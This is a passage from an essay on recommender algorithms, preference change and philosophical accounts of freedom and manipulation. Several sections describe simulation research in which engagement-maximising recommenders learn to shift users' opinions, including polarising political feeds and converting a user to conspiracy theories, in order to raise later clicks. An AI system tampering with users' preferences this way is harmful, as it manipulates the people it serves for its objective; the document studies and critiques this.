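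Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modelled this conflict on the generous assumption that the platform aims only to make its users happy. They compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away.

In the model, each user has an impulsive side, system 1, and a forward-looking side, system 2, whose preferences count as the user's real ones. The user sees a series of items, each of which appeals to system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and his co-authors call the content's moreishness. When an item appeals to system 1, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay.

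While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average, and costs it W, the value of doing something else. After each item, it stays interested with probability q. Once its interest ends, further items are worth nothing to it, but the user can't leave until one of them fails to appeal to system 1. If the user visits at all, then on average:

items viewed = 1/(1−q) + p/(1−p)

net benefit = (v−W)/(1−q) − pW/(1−p)

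If v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, System 2 is interested in ten items on average and gains 0.5 from each, for a total of 5. It loses 1 on every item after that.

| Moreishness (p) | Items viewed | Net benefit to user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0 (user stays away) |

A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement up to 15 items, and then its users would quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the level that maximises engagement leaves the user with no net benefit. The platform can't detect this problem from session length, because better content can produce the same figure. If p were 0 and q rose to about 0.93, users would also view 14 items on average, but their net benefit would be 7 instead of 1.

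The model partly supports trusting people's choices. System 2 decides whether to visit and foresees what system 1 will do, so nobody visits at an expected loss. Returning to a platform therefore shows that a visit is worth at least as much as the alternatives. But the platform could use up nearly all of the benefit before the user left.

Sugden's question also applies here, since the model assumes that system 2 is the real user. That seems fair when users side with system 2, as many did in an experiment that let them limit their own screen time. It is less clearly fair for someone who thinks she ought to prefer documentaries but has never enjoyed one. Moreishness isn't always bad either. In another version of the model, more moreish content is also more valuable to system 2, and engagement and benefit rise together at first and then diverge.

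Users could try to correct the platform's guess by changing how they behave. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out how much foresight this takes. In one example, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer who distracts her. She decides whether to start what the app suggests, but how long she listens depends on her impulses.

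Suppose the listener plays ten songs on average when the app suggests the singer and five when it suggests calm music. An app that maximises listening will favour calm music only if she turns the singer down more than half the time. Each time she does, she gives up some enjoyment now for better suggestions later. Shirali proves that users who look further ahead than a critical horizon can steer the algorithm towards their own interests, while the algorithm steers the rest towards its objective. This horizon can be long, but even a signal that takes slight effort, such as an extra click on a button with no other use, can shorten it considerably.

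Heylighen remarks that people come under unconscious influence because they don't want to make the effort to notice it. In Shirali's model, how much effort users need to make depends partly on whether the designer gives them that button.

### When recommendations change what people want

So far the user's wants have stayed fixed and the difficulty has been to find out what they are. But what people watch can also change what they like. Consider a system that chooses a user's first item in a two-period session:

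| First item | Chance she enjoys it | Chance she enjoys the next item | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |

Item A leaves the user's tastes unchanged, while item B shifts them towards something the system can supply very reliably. A system that maximises engagement in the first period alone picks A. One that maximises engagement over both periods picks B, even if it gives the second period only 40 per cent of the weight of the first.

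With B, the user gets what she wants in each period, judged by her tastes at the time, so revealed preference gives her no grounds for complaint. But suppose that, with her original tastes, she would have had only a 0.1 chance of enjoying the item that follows B. By those tastes, B scores 0.6 and A scores 1.2. The scores don't show which tastes should count, and they would be the same whether B was her first jazz record or her first conspiracy video.

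Researchers began to study this problem formally when platforms adopted reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error to maximise its reward over a whole sequence of actions. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) coined the term "user tampering" for when a system manipulates users' opinions to increase their later engagement. They also proposed a test that compares the system's policy with the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' preferences. If the two ever differ, the system is exploiting its influence.

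They then simulated a recommender that showed five artificial users 30 political articles each, from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. Seeing articles from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of the session identifying their views. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. Afterwards it got more clicks from left-wing articles, because the users now favoured them more strongly. It exploited its influence on every user except the centrist.

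In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried to measure how a recommender would shift users' preferences before a platform deploys it. In their simulation, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 on engagement, against 5.71 for a short-sighted one. When they judged the same recommendations by the users' initial preferences, the long-term system scored −0.08 and the short-sighted one 1.99. When they penalised the long-term system for shifting preferences, its engagement fell to 5.28, but its score on the initial preferences rose to 6.21.

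These simulations show that a system can find a tampering strategy where one exists, but not that real platforms use one, because the researchers built the opportunity into the artificial users. Carroll and his co-authors acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a long-term system would act on its incentive to manipulate.

The researchers also needed a standard for acceptable change, since people's tastes change anyway. One standard they used was how preferences would change if a recommender showed items at random, which they called natural shifts. But a random feed is an unusual environment, and penalizing departures from natural shifts would also discourage a system from introducing someone to jazz.

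Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, looked for a better standard and didn't find one. In their main example, a system can expose a man named Bob to conspiracy theories. He would hate this at first, valuing it at −100. Once exposed, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and values each further exposure at +100. If the system aims to satisfy whatever Bob wants at each moment, it will convert him in any session longer than two steps.

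Serving only his initial wants avoids this, but if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, the system will work to keep him one, even if he would otherwise have lost interest. Carroll and his co-authors compared eight possible objectives in all. Each either allowed undesirable influence or was so cautious that it would have the system do nothing in many situations. They also point out that the influence can seem welcome in a different story with the same mathematical structure, so a formula can describe a change in someone's wants without showing whether the change was good.

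Defenders of recommenders can reasonably reply that nobody's wants were ever free of influence. Drawing on research in psychology and economics, Kanwal and Tran describe four layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to values. All four change over a lifetime and form partly through interaction with other people and tools. Schools and health campaigns shape wants on purpose, often with public approval. Kanwal and Tran therefore propose regulating AI systems' influence on preferences instead of trying to prevent it. They say, among other things, that people should endorse the changes on reflection and that limits should guard against manipulation. This seems more realistic than freezing people's tastes, though somebody would still have to check whether the endorsement was sincere or another product of the system.

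Users may also be able to protect themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who deliberately ignore some recommendations to keep their opinions from drifting. It identifies conditions under which doing this leaves them better off in both the short and the long term, even though they consume less. Like Heylighen, who habitually questions every assumption, these users have to suspect that something is influencing them.

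A field experiment offers a rival explanation for the pattern in the two-period example. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a short-video platform that tried to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. During the campaign week, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and total use by 2.18 per cent, and use remained higher for several weeks afterwards.

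Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the algorithm missing information about users' preferences. The algorithm had rarely shown some users celebrity videos, so it had not detected that they liked them. The reminders produced that information, and the algorithm then recommended more celebrity content. On this account, the system changed its estimate of what people wanted, but their actual wants may have stayed the same.

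In the two-period example, the user might have had a 0.9 chance of enjoying the second item all along, and B only revealed this to the platform. Her clicks would be the same if B had changed her tastes. Luo and colleagues found patterns that fit discovery better than persuasion or novelty alone, including differences between users who had previously seen more and less celebrity content. Rising engagement is therefore weak evidence that a recommender has changed anyone's tastes. But Luo and colleagues also infer what users want from engagement, and someone still watching at 3 a.m. may not want to be, as in Kleinberg's model.

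### When people stop wanting to choose

Goertzel's worry, that people raised under a global brain might not want much freedom, is about a deeper change than a new taste in videos. The philosopher Jon Elster studied wants of this kind in his 1983 book *Sour Grapes*, named after the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. An adaptive preference is a want that has adjusted to what is available or imposed. Elster distinguished this from deliberately trying to change one's own character, since the fox doesn't decide to stop wanting grapes.

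Someone whose recommender has chosen well for her since childhood might never want to choose for herself. She could truthfully tell a researcher that she had all the freedom she wanted. Isaiah Berlin objected to defining freedom as being able to do what one wants, because people could then become freer by wanting less.

Goertzel also gave evidence against his own worry. He pointed to the speakers of Lojban who had found one another online, and told H+ Magazine that the internet had not made people noticeably more conformist. But he thought a glance at Twitter's trending topics could suggest a "collective imbecilic mind".

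The Lojban speakers show that a network can support unusual people, but they don't refute the worry, because a few eccentrics can flourish even if nearly everyone else stops wanting to choose. It would be stronger evidence against the worry if ordinary users who grew up with recommenders questioned advice as often as their parents did.

A more philosophical reply, close to Heylighen's comparison with culture, is that people who prize independence usually learned to do so from parents, schools and books. If their desire for independence is still their own, it is hard to say why a desire for guidance learned from a recommender is not.

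Bonicalzi, De Caro and Giovanola (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, describe two kinds of account of autonomy. On accounts like Frankfurt's, people are autonomous when they act on motives they recognise as their own. Manipulation is a problem for these accounts, because whatever shaped a person's desire may also have shaped her endorsement of it. On the other kind of account, people are autonomous when they can recognise and respond to good reasons for acting. These accounts handle manipulation better, but it is hard to draw a non-arbitrary line between influences that destroy autonomy and those that are an ordinary part of growing up. Bonicalzi and colleagues don't choose between the two, and they warn against assuming that the self was ever insulated from outside influence.

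The second kind of account suggests asking whether a contented user would notice if her recommender began to give her bad advice, and whether she could take over. This is more useful than asking whether she is content. A person who rarely chooses but would notice and could take over has delegated her choices, while a person who could not has lost something, even if she never misses it.

Recommendations can also add to what people want by helping them discover or form second-order desires, much as a perceptive friend can. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters and Spotify offered her a "sapphic" playlist. He also imagines Hao, a married man who has always known that he is bisexual but has given it little thought. When his feed fills with LGBTQ+ content, he begins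 to wonder whether this part of himself deserves more attention. In both cases, the recommendations prompt a question that the person answers for themselves.

Unlike most recommenders, though, the friend can explain why she made the suggestion. Brown's third example is Farah, a progressive Muslim woman living abroad, whose feed shows her content for conservative Muslim women. She concludes that she must be behaving like a conservative and distances herself from her family. But the system may have shown her the content because of her neighbourhood, in which case she has tried to overcome a trait she never had. Hao could be making the same mistake if he lives in a district with many LGBTQ+ residents.

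For this reason, Brown argues that recommenders can fully support self-understanding only if users can see why they are shown each item. A label such as "people like you watched this" isn't enough, because Farah needs to know whether "like you" refers to her behaviour or her address. Brown also wants users to have more control, but admits that the two aims can conflict. If House's playlists had always matched what she asked for, she might never have found the one that made her wonder. He suggests that a recommender could tell users which group's tastes theirs resemble and ask whether they want to see more.

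## Thought experiments: feeling free and being free

In H+ Magazine, Goertzel summarised how people often answer the worry that a global brain would enslave its members. They say that everyone would feel as free as they do now, and that freedom is more a feeling than an objective fact. Goertzel accepted that the feeling might survive, but he doubted that it proved much, because human minds are so good at "manufacturing the story of human freedom".

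People can feel that they made a choice when they didn't. In *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, Cavalli describes an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the face they found most attractive and then received a different one. Most didn't notice the switch and explained a choice they had never made. Someone who thinks freedom is a feeling can accept this result and still say the participants were free, because they felt free. To find out whether freedom is more than a feeling, philosophers imagine people who feel completely free and ask whether they still lack some freedom.

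### The contented slave

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Berlin compares gaining freedom by wanting less to treating a wounded leg by cutting it off. He then imagines a tyrant who conditions his subjects until they lose their original wishes and embrace the life he has invented for them. If freedom meant being able to do what one wants, the tyrant would have liberated them. Berlin thinks the tyrant has created the opposite of political freedom, even if his subjects feel free.

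Suppose a slave wants to do ten things and his master permits three of them, so he can do 30 per cent of what he wants. If the master trains him to want only those three, the figure rises to 100 per cent. Even if the slave is now content, he lacks negative freedom because his master still forbids the other seven.

A defender of the subjective view can point to Epictetus, the Stoic philosopher and former slave, who felt freer than his master. Epictetus trained himself to want less, whereas the tyrant trained his subjects to, so the defender might count a feeling of freedom only if the person would still have it after learning where it came from. That is a sensible amendment, but it abandons the claim that freedom is just a feeling, because freedom would then also depend on where the feeling came from, which the person may not know.

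Berlin also mentions a "hidden persuader" who conditions customers as the tyrant conditions his subjects. The customers' doors may all be open. Likewise, a recommender that blocks nothing can leave people with no wish to try a particular door, but they could still walk through it. If they have lost something, it is autonomy. Berlin objects to that too. He argues that reformers who steer people towards goals those people may not see are treating them as objects without wills of their own, even if the steering benefits them.

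### The silent intervener

In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) attacks the principle that people are responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. He imagines a man named Black, who wants Jones to do something but would rather not reveal himself unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to do what Black wants, Black does nothing. Otherwise Black will make him do it, using a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct interference in Jones's brain. Black can tell what Jones will decide because Jones's face has always twitched before one decision and never before the other.

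As it happens, Jones decides for his own reasons to do what Black wants. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt argues that responsibility depends on what actually leads a person to act, and that Jones is exactly as responsible as he would have been without Black, who played no part. Frankfurt contrasts him with a man who has already decided to act, then receives a terrible threat, forgets his decision and does the same thing out of fear. That man isn't responsible, because the threat produced his action.

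A travel assistant could work like Black. Suppose it books any partner hotel a traveller picks but reports that all other hotels are full. A traveller who picks a partner hotel for its swimming pool gets what she chose for her own reasons, so her choice was autonomous. But she has fewer options than she thinks, and the company has power over her that she doesn't know about. A defender of the subjective view can fairly say that her feeling of having chosen for herself is accurate, but she also falsely believes she could have stayed elsewhere, and would probably want to know that she couldn't.

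Frankfurt's critics reply that Jones does have an alternative. Uzquiano explains in *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* that Black has to wait for some sign of what Jones will decide, and Jones could have given a different one. Philosophers call this a flicker of freedom, and it seems a weak basis for responsibility if the sign is only a twitch. In the travel example the sign is a click on a rival hotel, which is more useful to the user than a twitch, because if enough customers clicked and then telephoned the "full" hotels, they would discover the trick.

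### The kindly master

The slave with a kind master has open doors and no hidden saboteur. To explain why the slave is still unfree, Pettit imagines a doorkeeper who would shut one of a person's doors if he disliked them. If the doorkeeper's goodwill were enough to make that person free, they could free themselves by flattering him. Pettit finds this absurd and concludes that a free person has no such doorkeeper.

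*Ensuring the Conditions of Agency* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) gives the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission, which he grants. Nobody interferes with her, but she is dominated. The paper also describes Russian oligarchs whose football clubs and yachts depend on staying in favour with the government. Mikhail Khodorkovsky, whose company controlled a large part of Russia's oil, spent nearly a decade in prison after a struggle with the government.

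The philosophers Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have argued that negative freedom can account for most such cases. The wife can vote and she can insult her husband, but she may not be able to do both, so his power prevents a combination of actions. This is a good reply unless the husband is so kind that he would never withhold permission, whatever she said. In that case the two sides really disagree, because Carter and Kramer think a power that its holder will certainly never use takes away almost no freedom, while Pettit thinks it still makes her dependent. A defender of the subjective view will add that she feels no dependence, but she can be dependent without feeling it, just as a slave who forgets his master is still a slave.

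The extreme case hardly arises with recommenders. Companies change their rankings regularly, and a takeover or a bad financial year can leave users with a less kindly master.

### Goertzel's argument

In all these cases, someone can block a person's options. Goertzel's concern was with influence that blocks nothing. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nora and Tom are each under unconscious influences, and these are equally strong.
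2. Nobody coordinates the influences on Nora, while an intelligence with aims of its own arranges the influences on Tom.
3. If two people are under equally strong unconscious influences, and an intelligence arranges one person's for its own aims while nobody coordinates the other's, the first person is less free.
4. So Tom is less free than Nora, even if they feel equally free.

The first two premises only describe the example, so the argument depends on the third. Goertzel offered it as a suspicion and said that such a person was less free "in some sense".

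Suppose Nora and Tom are each choosing between a holiday on the coast and one in the mountains, and without outside influence each would be equally likely to pick either. A heatwave and a film set by the sea raise Nora's chance of choosing the coast to 80 per cent. Tom's chance also rises to 80 per cent, but because a booking company that earns more from coastal hotels has arranged what he sees. Then the mountain hotels start paying the company more, so it rearranges Tom's screen and his chance of choosing the coast falls to 20 per cent, while Nora's stays at 80. The company can move Tom's chance by 60 percentage points when its interests change, but Nora's doesn't depend on anyone's interests. Measuring the influence on each of them before the payments changed would not have revealed this difference, because both chances had risen by the same amount.

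The philosopher Daniel Dennett drew a similar distinction in *Elbow Room* (1984), between causing something and controlling it. He argued that a controller must be able to drive a thing into whichever of its normal states the controller wants, which usually means watching it and correcting its course. The heatwave affects Nora but can't control her, because it has no goals. The company does partly control Tom. Dennett used the distinction to reassure people who feared that physics left them no freedom. He thought they were imagining the past as a puppeteer, though the past can't monitor anyone or respond to what they do.

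### Plum and Ernie

Dennett's distinction is contentious because of an older dispute about determinism, the idea that earlier events and the laws of nature fix everything that happens. Incompatibilists think that nobody could act freely, or be responsible for their actions, if determinism were true. Compatibilists think that people could. Incompatibilists often argue from cases of manipulation, and the best known come from Derk Pereboom's *Living without Free Will* (2001). In each of his four cases, Professor Plum kills Ms White for selfish reasons:

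| Case | What makes Plum reason selfishly |
|---|---|
| 1 | Neuroscientists adjust his brain from moment to moment by remote control |
| 2 | Neuroscientists programmed him at the start of his life |
| 3 | His family and community trained him rigorously as a child |
| 4 | Ordinary physical causes in a deterministic universe |

In all four cases, Plum meets the conditions that compatibilists have proposed for free action. He endorses his desire to kill White, the act fits his character, and he would have responded to different reasons. Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum isn't responsible in the first case. He then argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, so he isn't responsible in the fourth case either. If determinism is true, everyone is in the same position as Plum in the fourth case.

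Alfred Mele's zygote argument, in *Free Will and Luck* (2006), begins with Diana, a goddess who can predict everything that will happen in her deterministic universe. She assembles a fertilised egg atom by atom so that it will grow into a man, Ernie, who performs a particular action 30 years later. Ernie grows up thoughtful and self-controlled, and Diana never interferes again. If her plan means that Ernie isn't free, it is hard to see how he could have been free had an identical egg formed by chance. Mele doesn't commit himself to the conclusion, but he thinks compatibilists need to answer the argument.

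These arguments give incompatibilists a reason to reject Goertzel's third premise. Pereboom thinks that Plum lacks freedom because factors beyond his control produce his action, and physical causes are as far beyond his control as neuroscientists are. He adds that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had formed by accident, and had no aims, did what the neuroscientists do. Incompatibilists who believe in free will would ask whether Nora and Tom could each have chosen otherwise. Since the influences on Nora and Tom are equally strong, the answer should be the same for both.

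Some compatibilists also deny the difference, but they reason in the opposite direction. Michael McKenna suggests starting with the fourth Plum, an ordinary man, and working back. If he is responsible, and no difference between neighbouring cases matters, then even the first Plum may be responsible.

Other compatibilists look for a relevant difference between the cases in the series. One possible difference is bypassing, which means causing someone's action without going through their own beliefs, desires and deliberation. This explains what is wrong with overwriting an adult's values overnight, but it doesn't help with Ernie, who had no beliefs or desires for Diana to bypass. To distinguish him from a man who grew from a chance egg, compatibilists have to hold that Diana's intention itself makes a difference. In *Defeating Manipulation Arguments*, Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias (2017) defend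 a version of this view, arguing that a manipulator is the source of an action when the manipulator's aims would have brought it about across a wide range of circumstances. Ordinary causes don't control a person's actions in this way. The heatwave, for example, couldn't have adapted to keep influencing Nora once she started thinking about mountains.

The dispute about Ernie is mainly about whether people deserve blame, but Goertzel's argument need not be about blame. Pereboom can hold that nobody has free will and still object to neuroscientists controlling people remotely. Frankfurt's case doesn't settle the matter either, because, as John Martin Fischer showed in *Responsibility and Control* (1982), an incompatibilist can agree with Frankfurt that responsibility doesn't require control and still think that determinism rules out responsibility. Goertzel's third premise is more plausible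 if "free" means free from domination than if it means having free will.

Manipulation cases also rely on the reader's reactions. Someone who finds the neuroscientists sinister may mistake that reaction for a judgment about freedom. Experimenters have since investigated this possibility. Real influence is also much weaker than the manipulation of Plum, since Tom still goes where the company doesn't want him to one time in five.

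### Heylighen's reply from culture

Pereboom's third case describes an upbringing, which everyone has had. The point is similar to Heylighen's reply that people's existing environment isn't chaotic either, because their culture organises it. He regarded culture as already a global brain, though a slower one than he expected the internet to produce.

Culture shapes people more deeply than any recommender does today. A feed reaches people who already have a language and some opinions, both of which their culture gave them before they could object. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, quote the philosopher Joel Feinberg's remark that no one selects "his country, his language, his social community and traditions". Cavalli recalls the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis dismissing autonomy outside all influence as "a philosophical fantasy". Much of this influence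 is personal advice. Brown points out that people choose careers because friends or relatives think they would flourish as lawyers or mechanics, and that these recommendations help make them who they are.

Culture is not free of other people's aims either. Heylighen included government and the market among the forces that organise it, and his own example of driving on one side of the road illustrates this. About 83 per cent of Swedish voters chose to keep driving on the left in a 1955 referendum, but the state moved them to the right in 1967. Swedish drivers now keep right without thinking because the state, an organisation with aims, arranged for them to. Yet they seem no less free than drivers in a country where the rule grew out of custom.

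If arranging people's unconscious habits were enough to make them less free, these drivers would be less free than their neighbours. They aren't, so Goertzel's third premise is false as it stands. He could reply that culture does limit freedom, as Heylighen insisted, and that a global brain would limit it further. But then he needs to say what a global brain would add, since organisation alone isn't enough to limit freedom.

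### What a recommender might add to culture

One difference between cultures and recommenders is speed, as Heylighen conceded. Cultures usually change slowly enough for people to notice a custom, argue about it and compare it with their neighbours', whereas a company can change a ranking overnight. But speed also lets engineers fix a bad recommender in a day, while campaigners in China took decades to end foot-binding.

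Recommenders also adapt to individuals. Graff (2025) argues in *The Right to One's Own Reasons* that social media algorithms target personal weaknesses in a way that everyday interactions do not. In Graff's example, Alice sees photos of her friends at parties one evening and becomes dissatisfied with staying at home. The algorithm then shows her an advertisement for concert tickets, because it has learned that people like her tend to click on one at that point. Tailoring isn't wrong in itself, since good advice has to suit the person who gets it. But drivers who dislike a road rule can complain about it together, whereas Alice's friends see different posts and may not recognise her problem.

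The algorithm learned from users' responses when to show the advertisement, which is the kind of monitoring Dennett thought control required. Graff discusses a proposal by Pepp and colleagues that an influence is manipulative only if its tendency to produce its effect partly explains why it occurs. Suppose Alice's friend Brandon, knowing nothing of her mood, messages her at the same moment to invite her to the concert. He isn't manipulating her, because he would have sent the message whatever her mood. But the advertisement appears at that moment because it works then, even if nobody at the company ever thought about lonely evenings.

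Some customs would also pass this test. A tradition of wifely obedience may last partly because obedient wives teach it to their daughters. But that feedback takes generations and acts on whole populations, while a feed can respond to Alice within the hour.

Another difference is the number of sources. Most children hear different things from parents, teachers and friends, and learn to use one source to question another. Rubel and his co-authors imagine someone from an insular religious community whose leaders restrict information and define everyone's role. As an adult she may have the money to leave and nobody to stop her, yet she can hardly imagine another life. Her case supports both Heylighen and Goertzel. As Heylighen would expect, culture can do what Goertzel feared from a global brain, but it does so here because it comes close to having a single source. People now use several recommenders,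 which gives them some protection, though less if every company rewards the same behaviour.

The last difference is that the Swedish state and Swedish drivers both wanted to avoid collisions, whereas Tom wants a good holiday and the booking company wants its commission. These aims often coincide, and a conflict would do little harm if the company couldn't see how Tom responded. With feedback, it can steer him when their interests conflict.

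This suggests a narrower third premise: a person is less free when one source can adjust its influence to their responses, for aims that conflict with theirs, and they can't detect or contest it. The Swedish drivers no longer count as less free, since they knew about the change and shared its main aim. Tom still counts as less free if he doesn't know why his screen keeps showing beaches. The objection might not apply to an open global brain of the sort Heylighen wanted, because its users could examine its reasons and reject its advice. It does apply to an opaque commercial recommender, except to the extent that its users can go elsewhere or its aims match theirs.

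### Can a network with nobody in charge dominate anyone?

Heylighen's global brain organises itself, so it may seem that nobody in it could have the power the narrower premise describes. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit argued that only an agent, such as a person, a company or a state, can dominate people. A system or network can't. A traffic jam, for example, traps drivers but doesn't dominate them. On this view, a leaderless global brain would dominate nobody, although some people might use it to dominate others.

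Some critics of capitalism disagree, arguing that a labour market can dominate workers who have to take some job, even if no single employer has power over them. A recommender could dominate people in a similar way. Imagine a travel network that nobody owns and that ranks villages by past clicks. One village slips down the list, gets fewer visitors and therefore fewer clicks, and slips further. Its innkeepers are ruined although nobody decided to ruin them, and they have nobody to appeal to. Pettit could say that they don't depend on anyone's goodwill, but they may spend their days rewriting their web pages to suit the ranking, much as his flatterer courts the doorkeeper.

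Heylighen's position also contains a tension between having no leader and pursuing collective goals. He told H+ Magazine that the global brain would grow more intelligent and solve problems for the global collective as well as for individuals. The more consistently it pursued collective goals, the more it would resemble the "highly conscious, reflective, well-organized entity" that Goertzel had in mind. Pettit accepts that organised groups can be agents, so such an entity could dominate people. Having no leader therefore protects users only while the network is too incoherent to have aims, and such a network may fall short of the global brain Heylighen describes.

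Even an ordinary company raises a version of this problem. Graff looks for an intention to manipulate users in the company, its employees and the algorithm. Philosophers dispute whether companies or algorithms have intentions, and each employee may honestly deny having intended or foreseen the result. Graff therefore defends an "autonomy risk" view, on which an influence is wrong, other things being equal, if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could refrain. This makes the wrong a kind of negligence, in the same way that a housing company is at fault if its building collapses on its tenants, regardless of what it intended.

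Graff defines autonomy as acting for good reasons and making choices that fit one's own commitments and plans. If Alice has decided to spend her free evenings learning French, going to one concert instead does not harm her autonomy. But if her feed draws her away most weeks, she is no longer deciding how to spend her evenings.

The philosophers Nys and Engelen have objected that accidental influences make people act irrationally all the time, which is also part of Heylighen's point. Graff replies that autonomy comes in degrees and that curated feeds add a new risk to existing ones. We don't have to show that asbestos caused a particular cancer to know that exposing people to it was wrong. But researchers have measured the risk from asbestos, and they haven't done the same for curated feeds. Alice's story explains how a feed could make someone less autonomous, but not how often that happens.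 The view also requires an influencer who could refrain, so it may imply that nobody was at fault in the case of the ruined innkeepers.

### Freedom as something other people support

Rubel, Castro and Pham think that freedom requires both non-domination and an adequate degree of autonomy and agency. They call the combination "ecological non-domination" because it depends on both the person and their surroundings. It explains why the woman with the permissive husband is unfree even if she knows her own mind, and why the woman from the insular community is unfree even if nobody dominates her.

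They say algorithms can threaten these conditions by stirring up emotions and compulsions, by exploiting the limits of people's reasoning, or by making their social environment toxic. As an example of the first, they cite the writer Nir Eyal's four-step method for keeping people engaged with an app. A notification catches the user's attention, the user responds in the hope of a reward, the reward varies unpredictably, and the user then puts something into the app that makes leaving harder.

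Rubel and his co-authors illustrate this with the language app Duolingo, whose notifications sometimes try to make lapsed users feel guilty. But someone who has resolved to learn French may welcome the pressure, because it helps them act on a second-order desire instead of a passing one. The same technique can therefore support one user's autonomy and undermine another's.

Brusseau (2025), in *The Dilemma Between Euphoria and Freedom in Recommendation Algorithms*, presents a harder choice between two kinds of recommender. One finds a user's core preferences and reinforces them, which produces euphoria and a kind of authenticity. The other provokes unfamiliar interests, which offers the freedom to become someone new. If so, a list that puts a person's likeliest preferences first would be the less liberating kind, contrary to Heylighen's claim. But if the system picks the unfamiliar interests,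 it has more influence over who the user becomes, which is what worried Goertzel. The new interest could also be a conspiracy theory. Novelty would increase freedom more if users could decide when they wanted it and see where it came from.

A growing number of philosophers reject the idea that autonomy means independence from others. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that respect from other people is part of what makes a person autonomous, along with self-respect, the capacity to govern oneself and the actual use of that capacity. They distinguish autonomy from the sense of being autonomous, which can be mistaken. On their account, the subjective view is still partly right, because people who don't see themselves as capable of running their own lives lack part of what autonomy requires.

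These accounts largely answer the reply from culture, because they never claimed that influence in itself makes people less free. Brown imagines a mother whose proud son wants to be an oncologist. She asks him how he would feel about giving patients bad news several times a month. She influences him a great deal, and she knows exactly where he is vulnerable, but she gives him something to think about and he can answer her. A recommender could do the same by asking a question or giving its reasons. It would be doing something quite different if it learned which evenings he feels insecure and showed him advertisements for medical courses then.

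Laitinen and Sahlgren's account also covers the person Goertzel worried about most, who grows up under a global brain and never wants to choose. They base the right to respect for one's autonomy on a person's potential for self-government. If only people who were already autonomous had this right, nobody could object on those grounds to an upbringing that prevented someone from ever becoming autonomous. A contented user who never developed her potential would therefore have a complaint, even if she never thought to make it. In their view, AI systems can't literally have duties, so the complaint would be against the people who design and use them.

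## Judgment experiments: does it matter whether an influence is intended?

To test how people react to manipulation cases like Professor Plum's, psychologists have written two versions of a story that differ only in whether somebody arranged the main character's situation. If people judge the character differently in the two versions, they at least partly share Goertzel's suspicion about organised influence.

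### A food shortage, planned or accidental

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) asked 78 people to read about a small Eastern European country in the 1950s. Its government destroys farm machinery and food stores, and the cities run out of food. A group of industrial workers hears on the government news channel that a nearby village has a surplus, so they raid it, steal food and kill innocent people. In one version, the government caused the shortage on purpose to provoke the raid and start a war. In the other, it did so by mistake and felt terrible about the result. In both versions, the workers know of no plan, so they face the same hunger and temptation.

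Participants rated on a 7-point scale how much they agreed that the workers should take the blame. The average was 5.32 when the shortage was an accident and 4.35 when the government had planned the raid.

Perhaps a plotting government simply draws people's anger away from the workers. In their next study, with 334 participants, Phillips and Shaw therefore had the government plot in both versions. It always intended a raid on the village of Shaki, but the workers raided either Shaki or another village, Nobi. Participants blamed the government about equally in the two cases. They blamed the workers slightly less for raiding the intended village (3.89) than for raiding the other one (4.27). But the workers had heard that Shaki had spare food, so participants may instead have blamed them more for raiding Nobi because it made less sense as a way to get food.

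The later studies looked for the reason behind the effect. One possible explanation was that people have a fixed amount of blame to assign, so blaming the government more leaves less for the workers. Phillips and Shaw favoured a causal explanation, that when a plan succeeds, people see the planner as having made the workers act. To compare the two, they gave each of 405 people one of four stories about different characters. People blamed the main character about 0.73 points less when a third party had intended the act. In a statistical analysis, ratings of whether the third party "made" the character act accounted for about 0.49 points of this difference, and ratings of whether the third party had acted wrongly accounted for almost none.

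In the last study, which had 300 participants, some people rated how far the situation, such as the lack of food, had caused the act. Their ratings were about the same whether or not anyone had planned the situation. Others rated whether the third party had made the character act, and they agreed much more when the third party had planned the situation (5.27, against 3.51). So people apparently thought hunger influenced the workers equally in both cases, but saw the workers as controlled only when someone had planned it. Nora and Tom, the holidaymakers under equally strong influences, differ in the same way. This result is the best evidence that Goertzel's suspicion is common.

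The causal account is less certain than the effect. Participants gave all their ratings in one sitting, so some may have felt lenient towards the workers first and then decided that the government must have controlled them. Phillips and Shaw tested this reverse explanation in an earlier study, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

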